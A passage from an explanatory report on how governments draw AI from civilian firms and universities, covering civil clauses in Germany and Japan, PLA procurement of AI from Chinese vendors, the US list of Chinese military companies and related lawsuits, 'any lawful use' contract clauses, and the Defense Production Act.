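The wording of a topic seems to matter in its own right, apart from whether open competitions attract better firms. Howell and colleagues found that open competitions also benefited firms that had previously applied for specified topics. Within the traditional competitions, more loosely worded topics led to more patenting. Open competitions did attract younger firms, including the weapons company Anduril, which won its first federal contract this way in 2019 and at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023.

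These results cover small firms doing applied work, and patents are a poor measure of basic science. Still, the results match the history of AI. ARPA's early grants resembled the Air Force's open competitions, and its later grants under Heilmeier resembled the specified ones. At both agencies, detailed conditions tied researchers more closely to the sponsor, and the Air Force also got less new technology when it set them.

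### How universities refuse, and how governments respond

Some universities try to avoid these effects by refusing military work. In Germany, around 70 have adopted a "civil clause", a commitment to do research only for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen passed an early one in 1986. Most clauses have no penalties, and they are hard to apply to research with both civilian and military uses.

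In July 2024, Bavaria banned civil clauses, which limit a university's research to civilian uses. The law also says that state universities should cooperate with the armed forces, and the state can require them to do so if national security demands it. Supporters argue that a civil clause lets a majority in a university's senate restrict what a colleague may study, and that a country that relies on its army should not exclude it from public laboratories. Opponents consider the law an attack on universities' self-government, and some challenged it in Bavaria's constitutional court. Article 5 of the German constitution still protects an individual professor's freedom of research, so the ban mainly affects universities as institutions. Its immediate effect was probably small, because Bavaria's universities had not adopted civil clauses. Unlike universities with such clauses, China's defence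 universities have military research as a large part of their purpose.

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, declared in 1950 and 1967 that scientists should not do research for war. In 2015 the defence ministry started a basic research fund open to universities, and the fund's budget soon grew to about ¥11 billion. In March 2017 the council reaffirmed its declarations. It objected that officials of the ministry's procurement agency would monitor the projects, and asked universities to review applications on ethical as well as technical grounds.

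Universities submitted 58 applications to the fund in 2015 and only 12 in 2018. The statement cannot explain the whole decline, because the number had already dropped to 23 in 2016. The debate that led to the statement and the low success rate in the first year may also have discouraged applicants. In 2022 the council's president acknowledged that it was no longer realistic to separate dual-use research cleanly from other research.

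In 2020 Prime Minister Suga Yoshihide refused to appoint six of the council's nominees and never fully explained why. A law passed in June 2025 converts the council from a state body into a separate corporation in October 2026, with auditors appointed by the prime minister. The government says this makes the council more independent, and the prime minister does lose the power to appoint its members. Critics reply that outside auditors and evaluators give the government a new way to influence the council. Governing-party politicians had complained about the council's position on military research, but this does not prove that the restructuring was a punishment for the 2017 statement.

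Researchers can also put pressure on a university from outside. In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened an AI centre with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He quickly did so, and they called off the boycott within days. The centre stayed open and KAIST did not give up military research. The boycott probably worked because the researchers asked for something the university could grant with little sacrifice, and because a university needs foreign colleagues more than it needs any single sponsor.

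### What $200 million means to a frontier laboratory

Nearly all of this evidence comes from organisations that depended heavily on military money or were small enough for a grant to matter. That dependence faded even in computing. Roland and Shiman report that the federal government paid for about two-thirds of American computer research in the 1950s but only 15 per cent by 1979.

Frontier AI laboratories are at the far end of this trend. In July 2025 the US defence department made agreements with several of them, including Anthropic's contract for up to $200 million, which covers two years. Spread evenly, that is at most $100 million a year. As a share of the $18 billion projected for 2026, this is

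100 ÷ 18,000 ≈ 0.56 per cent.

The share shrinks further if revenue exceeds the projection. At $60 billion a year, it would be about a sixth of one per cent.

Suppose the military then asks for a condition that other customers dislike. If the laboratory accepts and loses customers who account for 1 per cent of its $18 billion revenue, it gives up $180 million a year to keep $100 million from the military, so it would do better to refuse. By contrast, an academic physics department in 1949 had almost nobody else to ask for money.

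The military can have more influence over an AI company than its share of the company's revenue suggests. A company that spends more than it earns may value any reliable customer, and a first contract can lead to much larger ones, as it did for Anduril. Some executives and researchers also want to work on defence for its own sake. But a company that does not want the work can afford to lose a contract that brings in little of its revenue. To make such a company do the work, the government has to threaten its other business or use a legal power to compel it.

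## How the Chinese military draws on civilian firms and universities

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys some of its AI by publishing tenders and paying the winner, even though the Chinese government has broad legal powers to compel companies and can threaten their other business. The best public evidence on these purchases comes from two studies of PLA documents by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

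### From a military requirement to a civilian laboratory

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, and the party's Central Military Commission commands it. Xi Jinping, the party's leader, chairs the commission. Since a reorganisation in 2016, two bodies inside the commission have dealt with technology. The Science and Technology Commission looks for promising research and supports it early, while the Equipment Development Department plans and oversees weapons purchases. The army, navy and air force also have their own equipment departments.

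Suppose a naval unit wants software that picks out ships in satellite photographs. Its request would typically reach a civilian laboratory as follows:

1. The unit writes down what it needs, within the plans and budget that its superiors have approved.
2. A procurement office decides how much of the requirement is secret. It shows secret work only to suppliers with the right certificates and publishes the rest as a tender, often on a website that the PLA opened in 2015 to attract new suppliers.
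3. The laboratory registers as a supplier and sends in a bid.
4. The office chooses a winner and publishes an award notice. According to McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, most notices also name up to three bidders, and about three-quarters give the price.
5. The unit tests and accepts the software. For weapons, resident military representatives do this, under a system that China took over from the Soviet Union.

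A firm can sell the PLA ordinary office software with little more than a business licence. To work on weapons, it may need a production licence from the defence industry regulator, a secrecy certificate and a separate qualification as a military contractor. The secrecy certificate requires secure rooms, isolated computers, vetted staff and strict limits on foreign investors. A small start-up has to pay for all this before it knows whether it will win a contract, and it can't see secret tenders until it has the certificate. To reduce the burden, the government twice shortened the list of products that need a production licence, in 2015 and 2018, and in 2017 it merged the contractor qualification with a separate quality certificate.

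Both the PLA and civilian ministries must agree to changes like these, and neither can overrule the other. In January 2017 the party therefore created a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, which Xi also chairs, to set policy and settle disputes between the two sides. Unlike the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, it isn't known to order particular private companies to work on a project.

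### New wording and new institutions since 2022

Chinese officials now say "military-civil fusion" much less often in public. Xi used the phrase in his report to the 2017 party congress but left it out of his report to the October 2022 congress. He referred instead to an "integrated national strategic system", in which economic and military planning support each other. The party kept the newer phrase in its proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026.

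McFaul and colleagues consider the reasons for the change unclear and the underlying goals the same. One plausible reason is that the old phrase had become risky to use. In 2020 the US government began refusing visas to some Chinese graduate students because of their universities' links to military-civil fusion. In 2021 Congress made such links a ground for blacklisting companies, so a firm that publicised its part in the strategy was providing evidence that could be used to blacklist it.

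In March 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, whose duties include coordinating military and civilian science. The party did not announce the end of the 2017 commission, so outsiders cannot easily tell how the two divide the work. Around the same time, local governments opened offices for defence mobilisation, which local military commands had largely run until then. In April 2024 the PLA dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had been responsible for space, cyber and electronic warfare, and divided its work among three smaller forces.

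Corruption has also disrupted military purchasing. In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department asked the public for information about corrupt deals going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu headed the department for most of that period. He lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, and the party expelled him the following year for taking and paying bribes. If bribes decided some contracts, the published rules don't fully explain who could win them.

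### The Seven Sons and other universities

Seven public universities have especially close ties to the PLA, and Chinese writers call them the "Seven Sons of National Defence". They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. They answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, a civilian ministry that includes the defence industry regulator. The PLA's own National University of Defense Technology is instead under the direct command of the Central Military Commission.

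All seven universities won AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, 114 in total, according to McFaul and colleagues. Northwestern Polytechnical won 33, including one worth almost $700,000 for an algorithm that the notice describes only as "a certain model". Harbin Engineering University won one for software to reorganise a swarm of underwater drones during a mission. The seven still had to bid for much of this work, but they already had the laboratories, certificates and military contacts that a new supplier lacks.

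These ties have led to trade restrictions abroad. The US government has had Northwestern Polytechnical on a trade blacklist since 2001. Attack of the Fanboy's *Chinese university with military ties buys Nvidia chips despite trade ban*, citing Reuters, reports that in October 2026 the university nevertheless published a record of buying two restricted Nvidia H200 AI chips through another company for about $123,000. Two chips are far too few to train a large model, but the university had also signed five contracts that year to rent computers with H200 chips, which may matter more.

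Universities with a more civilian character also won AI contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven, one of them for software that generates virtual targets for drones. McFaul and colleagues checked 51 universities that had won at least two contracts against an Australian think tank's ratings of their military links. The think tank had rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and had not rated the other eight. East China Normal University was rated low risk but won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings, so a foreign university that relied on the rating would have missed this work.

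### What a firm can refuse

Tenders and certificates are invitations. A firm that finds the paperwork too expensive, or fears American sanctions, can decide not to bid.

Party organisations inside firms report to higher party bodies, not to the PLA, which would have to go through those bodies to use them. The party's constitution requires an organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law obliges firms to let it operate. In a state-owned firm, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private firm, its formal role is to promote party policy and see that the firm obeys the law, and it has no vote on whether to accept a contract. An ambitious party secretary may have more influence than the formal role provides, especially if the secretary is also the firm's founder.

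Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to support and assist intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law covers both military and civilian intelligence agencies, and anyone who obstructs their work risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. An officer could plausibly use the law to demand a customer's files from a cloud computing company. It is less clear that the officer could make the company build a targeting system, because the law concerns intelligence work and does not mention weapons development.

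The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. A company would struggle to enforce this requirement, since China's courts are barred from hearing lawsuits about acts of state in national defence.

The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further, but most of its powers apply only after the legislature's standing committee orders a mobilisation. The state can then requisition property, with compensation, and assign military production to civilian factories. A drone maker, for example, could have to fill the PLA's orders before those of its farming customers. In peacetime the law mostly requires preparation, such as keeping reserves of materials. A revision of the National Defence Law that took effect in 2021 widened the grounds for mobilisation to include threats to the country's "development interests", a phrase that could cover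 a trade embargo. China has not ordered a national mobilisation under the 2010 law.

Officials may not need any of these laws to make firms obey. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within two weeks the regulators had stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. The dispute did not concern the PLA, but a manager who remembers it will expect a large loss from offending the government. In Feaver's model, that expectation makes obedience likely even if the chance of punishment is small.

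### Who won the contracts

In a September 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related work from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched project titles for keywords and separately had an OpenAI language model judge each notice. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. They defined AI-related work broadly, including drones, virtual reality and data collection as well as language models, but excluded medical systems.

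The notices named 1,560 winners. The study examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's. It used their self-descriptions to classify them as state-owned enterprises, research institutions or "nontraditional vendors", meaning firms that reported no state ownership. The 243 nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups.

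The state-owned firms won more of the money, as these figures for the 338 repeat winners show:

| | State-owned firms | Nontraditional vendors | Research institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed value ($ million) | 242.9 | 100.8 | 43.4 |
| Average contract ($) | 747,340 | 170,048 | 161,438 |
| Contracts with no disclosed value (%) | 21 | 22 | 36 |
| Bids that won (%) | 63 | 61 | 61 |

Nontraditional vendors received about 26 per cent of the disclosed money and state-owned firms about 63 per cent. The China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radar and other military electronics, won 90 contracts. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties.

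The similar success rates are weak evidence that private firms now compete on equal terms, because each notice lists no more than three bidders. A small firm that came fifth in ten competitions would not appear in the figures, and neither would one that gave up on getting a certificate. The study acknowledges that its data on failed bids are incomplete.

Some "nontraditional" vendors also have ties to the state, though they are newer and more commercial than the old arms conglomerates. Sichuan Tengden won six contracts and sold the PLA a medium-sized combat drone, one of the first known cases of a firm outside state ownership supplying a complete weapons system. Its founder had been a senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two regional governments had invested in it. The most successful vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for translating speech.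 It was a subsidiary of the speech recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek sold its shares and iFlytek executives became its ultimate owners. The US government had blacklisted iFlytek in 2019 over its role in surveillance.

Most of the repeat vendors were less prominent. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, including 73 from 2015 to 2017, when the government was heavily promoting civil-military fusion. Chinese technology companies were also booming in this period, so the policy may not explain why these vendors were founded.

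Because the study left out secret contracts, it probably missed the most sensitive work. It also did not classify the 1,222 suppliers that won only one contract, which account for about 43 per cent of the notices. If most of these were small private firms, the study understates the private share. The disclosed contracts totalled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny fraction of a defence budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. There were 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent, although the study gives 16 per cent.

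### What the PLA asked for

CSET's second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines tenders, the step before contracts are awarded. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from the same two years and concentrates on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. The researchers used a language model to translate the tenders, then read a large subset and checked the Chinese text.

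The PLA wanted AI for a wide range of tasks. In one tender, it sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In another, it sought software to predict the course of political events from news and other public sources. Other tenders were for systems to find American ships and submarines, recognise people by how they walk, or make and detect deepfakes. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is particularly interested in software that helps commanders make decisions because it doubts the quality of its officers.

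Most of the budgets were small, and many projects had to finish within three to six months. The study found no tenders for major weapons. According to the study, this suggests that the PLA was experimenting with prototypes, and the unusually specific wording suggests that it was trying to reach commercial firms that had never worked for it. State arms conglomerates had struggled with this kind of technology, so the PLA had a practical reason to look elsewhere.

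Detailed tenders may not be a good way for the PLA to draw on civilian firms. If Chinese firms respond to them as small American firms did to the US Air Force's tightly specified grants, the PLA will get loyal suppliers who make what it already knows how to describe. Nobody appears to have tested this in China.

A tender is evidence only of what somebody in the PLA wanted, and some projects may have failed or never started. Probasco and colleagues did not count tenders by type, because many covered several tasks or gave too little detail, so the study cannot show which purposes mattered most. Other researchers will find the study hard to check, since the tenders are no longer online and it omits references to individual documents because of their sensitivity.

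### Is every Chinese firm an arm of the military?

Some American officials think the distinction between civilian and military firms in China has little meaning. In 2019 Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued that China would almost certainly give its armed forces any useful technology it could obtain. His argument is strong as a claim about the government's power to obtain technology from Chinese companies. A company has no independent court to appeal to if an official asks it to help the PLA, and the law may forbid it to reveal the request, so its foreign partners have no reliable way to find out. The government also rarely needs to coerce anyone, since many organisations want the work, and 3,789 of them bid for two years of AI contracts.

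In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued that foreign observers had treated a Chinese ambition as though it had already been achieved, and that private companies still faced serious obstacles to military work. The policy's existence supports their argument, since a government that could simply order private firms to serve the PLA would not have spent years trying to simplify their permits. McFaul and colleagues later found more private participation than Kania and Laskai's account suggests. But they too conclude that newcomers face high barriers and that state-owned firms remain sheltered from competition, especially in major weapons.

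Kania and Laskai describe the PLA's purchasing better than Ford does. Ford's argument is strongest for things a firm already has, such as customer data or a finished program, because an official can obtain them with a single demand. Forcing reluctant engineers to invent something over a year is much harder, because they can leave or work slowly, and the official may not understand the work well enough to notice the slow pace.

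The PLA can also use some commercial AI without the maker's help. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (November 2026) describes a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. Procurement records in the report show that the PLA sought servers able to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba for a command system. It also explored using Chinese models on isolated networks. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models for anyone to download, so this use alone is not evidence that either company agreed to it.

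The committees' evidence about Zhipu, another leading Chinese AI developer, suggests closer contact with the military. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The purpose of the visits is not public, and they might have been for sales meetings, technical support or something more sensitive.

### The American list of "Chinese military companies"

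The US government has to decide which firms to treat as military, although it cannot see most of this. Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Department of Defense to list "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The definition covers firms that the PLA owns or controls, and also "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. A firm that the PLA does not control can still be a contributor if it holds a military production licence, is located in a fusion industrial park or is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

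The department's first list, published in 2020 under an older law, named 20 companies. The list of 8 June 2026 names 188, up from about 130 a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The number of separate businesses is smaller, because 48 of the 65 additions are subsidiaries of companies already listed, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The new names include Alibaba, the search and AI company Baidu, and the carmaker BYD. The department had published a similar list in February and quickly withdrawn it. According to Fortune (2026), the June version restored two memory chip makers missing from the February one.

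Listing restricts some business tied to the department but is not a general ban. Since 30 June 2026 the department may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies, though Cleary Trade Watch (2026) expected little immediate effect because of the kind of companies involved. From 30 June 2027 the ban will also cover goods and services that reach the department through its contractors. For example, a contractor that uses a listed firm's cloud service in a product for the US Army would have to replace that service. Universities also cannot use the department's money for basic research with a listed company.

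The indirect effects have come sooner. The Pentagon cannot hire contractors whose lobbyists also work for companies on its list, so lobbyists dropped their Chinese clients, according to Fortune. Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon*, citing Reuters, reports that Alibaba parted with dozens of lobbyists.

#### Denials and lawsuits

Alibaba, Baidu and BYD all deny that they are military companies. Alibaba sued the Pentagon on 23 June 2026. In its complaint, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, Alibaba says that no member of its "independent board" has any military affiliation and that it makes products for retail, logistics and business computing, not for weapons or intelligence.

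The department's stated grounds, as summarised in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*, are that Alibaba is indirectly affiliated with the body that supervises state-owned firms and is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Much of the supporting evidence consists of news reports. Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate* (2026) finds that these largely document Alibaba's alignment with the government, including by selling censorship software to other companies. Alibaba replies that every company in China, including American ones, has to obey Chinese regulations. This is a good answer to the charge that it complies with censorship law, but a weaker defence of its choice to sell the software. Even so, those sales are evidence of service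 to the party and the civilian state, and do not establish a link to the PLA.

The case of WuXi AppTec, a drug research company, gives reason to read the department's claims carefully. On 7 August 2026 a federal judge in Washington blocked the company's listing while its lawsuit continues. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the department had claimed that a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32 per cent of WuXi. The actual holding was about 0.001 per cent, owned through one of the aircraft maker's investment funds, and WuXi shares made up 5.32 per cent of that fund. The alleged link to the PLA was a drug study at a military hospital, for which a European company was the applicant and a WuXi subsidiary was an outside laboratory. Within weeks of the listing, customers had ended or paused work with WuXi. The department may list the company again if it can give accurate reasons.

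The federal appeals court for Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled on two more companies that month. On 14 August, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), it told a lower court to reconsider the case of DJI, the world's largest drone maker. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* reports that the lower court had been wrong to rely only on the unclassified evidence. The public may therefore never see the evidence that decides the case. Four days later, in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the appeals court ruled in favour of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. *James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026), published by Hesai's law firm, Akin, describes the ruling as the first to give companies a constitutional right to due process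 before a listing becomes final.

On 26 October a federal judge in California barred the government from denying contracts to companies for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Alibaba remains on the blacklist, and the judge wants to examine the Pentagon's evidence before deciding whether it belongs there.

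## Contracts, compulsory orders and clearances in the United States

An American company can challenge most government demands in an independent court, which a Chinese company cannot do. The Department of War therefore gets most of its AI by agreement, and much of the conflict between the military and AI companies is about what those agreements allow.

### The "any lawful use" clause

In June and July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. At least two of the four were "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules and let both sides negotiate terms. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at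 AI firms, who found the department an attractive customer despite its contracting rules and preferred contracts that were quick, flexible and open to negotiation.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The order binds the officials who sign contracts, not the companies, and it means those officials can no longer negotiate over which lawful uses to allow.

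The new clause reverses the usual practice for commercial software, which the government buys under the seller's standard licence if that licence is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. Suppose a model's usage policy forbids tracking people without their consent, and a Navy unit wants to use it to track a suspected arms smuggler. Under the standard licence, the unit would have to ask the company for an exception, whereas under the new clause it would only need its own lawyers to agree that the tracking is legal.

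Besides the argument from civilian control, the clause is useful in practice because an officer planning an operation needs to know in advance that the software will be available. The best argument against it is that some uses are lawful only because they used to be impractical. Agencies can often buy people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could turn that data into detailed records of millions of people before Congress has considered whether to allow it.

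With the supplier's limits gone, enforcing the law is left largely to the military itself. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, President Trump made commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties when their organisations use AI. Under the memorandum, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

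Hegseth's memorandum also calls for the newest models to be running on military systems within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to faster work, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A company that wants three months to check how a new model behaves in military use is at a disadvantage against one that will deliver its model in four weeks.

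### What the classified-network deals still restrict

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks at the end of February 2026, hours after the government moved to exclude Anthropic for refusing the clause. The part of the text that OpenAI published permits "all lawful purposes" and says the model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the model for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use the service without a further contract change.

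The limit on weapons adds little to the rules that already applied. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons. The department can also rewrite the directive, and the June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. If a court agreed, the clause would be a stronger limit than it first appears, but outsiders have seen too little of the contract to be sure.

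OpenAI's technical arrangements may protect it better than the wording of its contract does. It provides the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and assigns staff with security clearances to the work. The model therefore can't run on a drone that is out of contact with the cloud, and OpenAI may notice some kinds of misuse. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's limits on military use, by contrast, were purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see what the department did with its model.

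Google made a classified agreement in April 2026, reportedly for "any lawful government purpose". It has not published the contract. Press accounts describe a statement that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. They also report that Google cannot veto lawful operations and must help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If those accounts are right, Google has given up most of its means of preventing the uses it says are not intended.

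In May the department announced a larger group of suppliers for its classified networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chip maker Nvidia and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. Microsoft and Amazon have said little about their terms. The department had already planned to put xAI's model, Grok, on both classified and unclassified networks. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* argues that such plans shift authority over decisions in war, because the models affect what information commanders receive. Its concern is the suppliers' influence over the military, which an "any lawful use" clause does not reduce.

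Each supplier has less bargaining power because the Pentagon has others to choose from. In February Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised the company's concerns. The Pentagon can replace one model with another, though this takes time and retraining, whereas the Soviet army often accepted poor goods because it could not easily change factories. A supplier has more bargaining power if its model is clearly the best at something the military needs, but only until a competitor catches up.

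### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the government require suppliers to prioritise its orders, using ratings like those Groves used for the atomic bomb. The president has delegated this power to several departments. The Pentagon rates roughly 300,000 orders a year, mostly for routine military supplies. Suppliers must fill orders rated DX first, then those rated DO, then unrated ones.

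For an AI company, the scarce resource would probably be computing capacity. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, with 7,000 serving customers and 3,000 training its next model. If the Army places a rated order that needs 4,000 chips, the company must supply them, even if it has to delay both the training run and a bank's order. The bank could not claim damages for that delay, because the Act protects suppliers who comply with rated orders.

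The original Act of 1950 had seven sets of powers, including requisitioning property, fixing prices and wages, and settling labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress let four of them expire in 1953. The present Act therefore lets the government place orders with an AI company but not seize its model. A provision of the military draft law allows the government to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but nobody has tested it on software.

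The Act also limits when the government may use it. The president must consider a priority order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", a test that leaves him wide discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a second condition, that the material must be scarce, critical and impossible to obtain otherwise without significantly disrupting the civilian market. But the statute attaches this condition to controls on a material's general distribution among civilian buyers. On that reading, the government would not have to meet it for an individual order to a single company.

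#### Can it force a company to retrain a model?

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Act to compel it to supply its model, Claude, without restrictions. He never issued the order, so no court has ruled on whether he could. The answer probably depends on which of three things the government demanded:

1. More of the existing service, ahead of other customers and on the usual terms.
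2. The same model without the contractual limits on its use.
3. A different model, which the company would have to retrain so that it no longer refused certain requests.

The first is close to what the Act already does for aircraft parts. A company might object that a model is neither a material nor a service, but the Act's broad definitions include products and technical information.

The second demand is a harder case. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, since its policy for the military had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government could reply that the phrase covers commercial matters such as price and delivery, and that a company should not escape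 the Act by writing its objections into its standard contract. The government also writes the rules and could change them. The demand is less intrusive than it sounds, because Anthropic's limits were only contractual and removing them would have required no engineering.

The company has a stronger case against the third demand. The same rules let it reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a model without its trained refusals is arguably a new product. The company could also claim that choices about what a model will say are protected speech, and that forcing it to retrain the model would violate the First Amendment. The government would answer that it was ordering a tool and point to March 2020, when Trump invoked the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators, and the order never faced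 a serious legal test.

Reluctant engineers would be as hard to supervise as in China, and the Act does not let the government conscript those who resign. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a priority order can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier laboratory, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

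#### Information and the expiry date

The Act also lets the government demand information, by subpoena if necessary, to study the industries that defence depends on. In October 2023 President Biden used this power to require companies training the largest AI models to report their plans, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the government kept the underlying power, which can require companies to disclose what they are doing but not to change it. The government still uses the Act to survey industry. Newsroom America lists a November 2026 survey of about 500 manufacturers that use 3D printing and similar methods.

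Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap funding law, moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the funding law in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On 22 October, after the original expiry date, he invoked the Act's financing powers for the oil industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

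If the Act expires, the government would lose the power to issue new priority contracts, as it did during a lapse in October and November 2025. However, Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could arguably keep placing priority orders under contracts that already had a rating. An AI company with such a contract might therefore still receive priority orders during a lapse, while other AI companies could not be given new ones until Congress acted.

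A bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would extend the Act for five years and let the president use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A cabinet secretary could then no longer use it simply because contract talks had broken down. But presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority and have done so dozens of times, so the new condition might be easy to meet.

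### Clearances and secret patents

A company needs a facility clearance before it can hold classified information, and a government agency or cleared contractor has to sponsor it for one. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines its ownership, managers, premises and procedures. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while its restrictions on military use were in force. The process evidently tests whether a company can keep secrets and doesn't require it to agree with the department about how to use AI.

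A clearance gives the agency some say over how the company governs itself. The most senior manager and the head of security must hold personal clearances, and the board must formally exclude any director who does not need or cannot get one. If foreign investors have too much influence, the agency can insist on changes. One of the strictest is a proxy agreement, under which the foreign owners hand most of their voting rights to American citizens approved by the agency. Staff who work on classified projects also need clearances, which generally excludes foreign nationals. This significantly restricts AI laboratories, which recruit researchers worldwide.

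A company can avoid the controls that come with classified work by refusing such work, or limit them by putting it in a separate subsidiary. Once the company depends on the income, the threat of losing its clearance can be as effective as an order. Courts offer limited protection, because judges have been reluctant to review the reasons for denying an individual's clearance since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Oppenheimer's case had already shown how much the denial of a clearance can damage a career.

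The government can also impose secrecy on people who have never sought a clearance or a contract. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publishing a private invention would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it indefinitely. About 6,000 orders are in force. Disclosure can bring two years in prison. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, though secrecy makes the invention's value difficult to prove.

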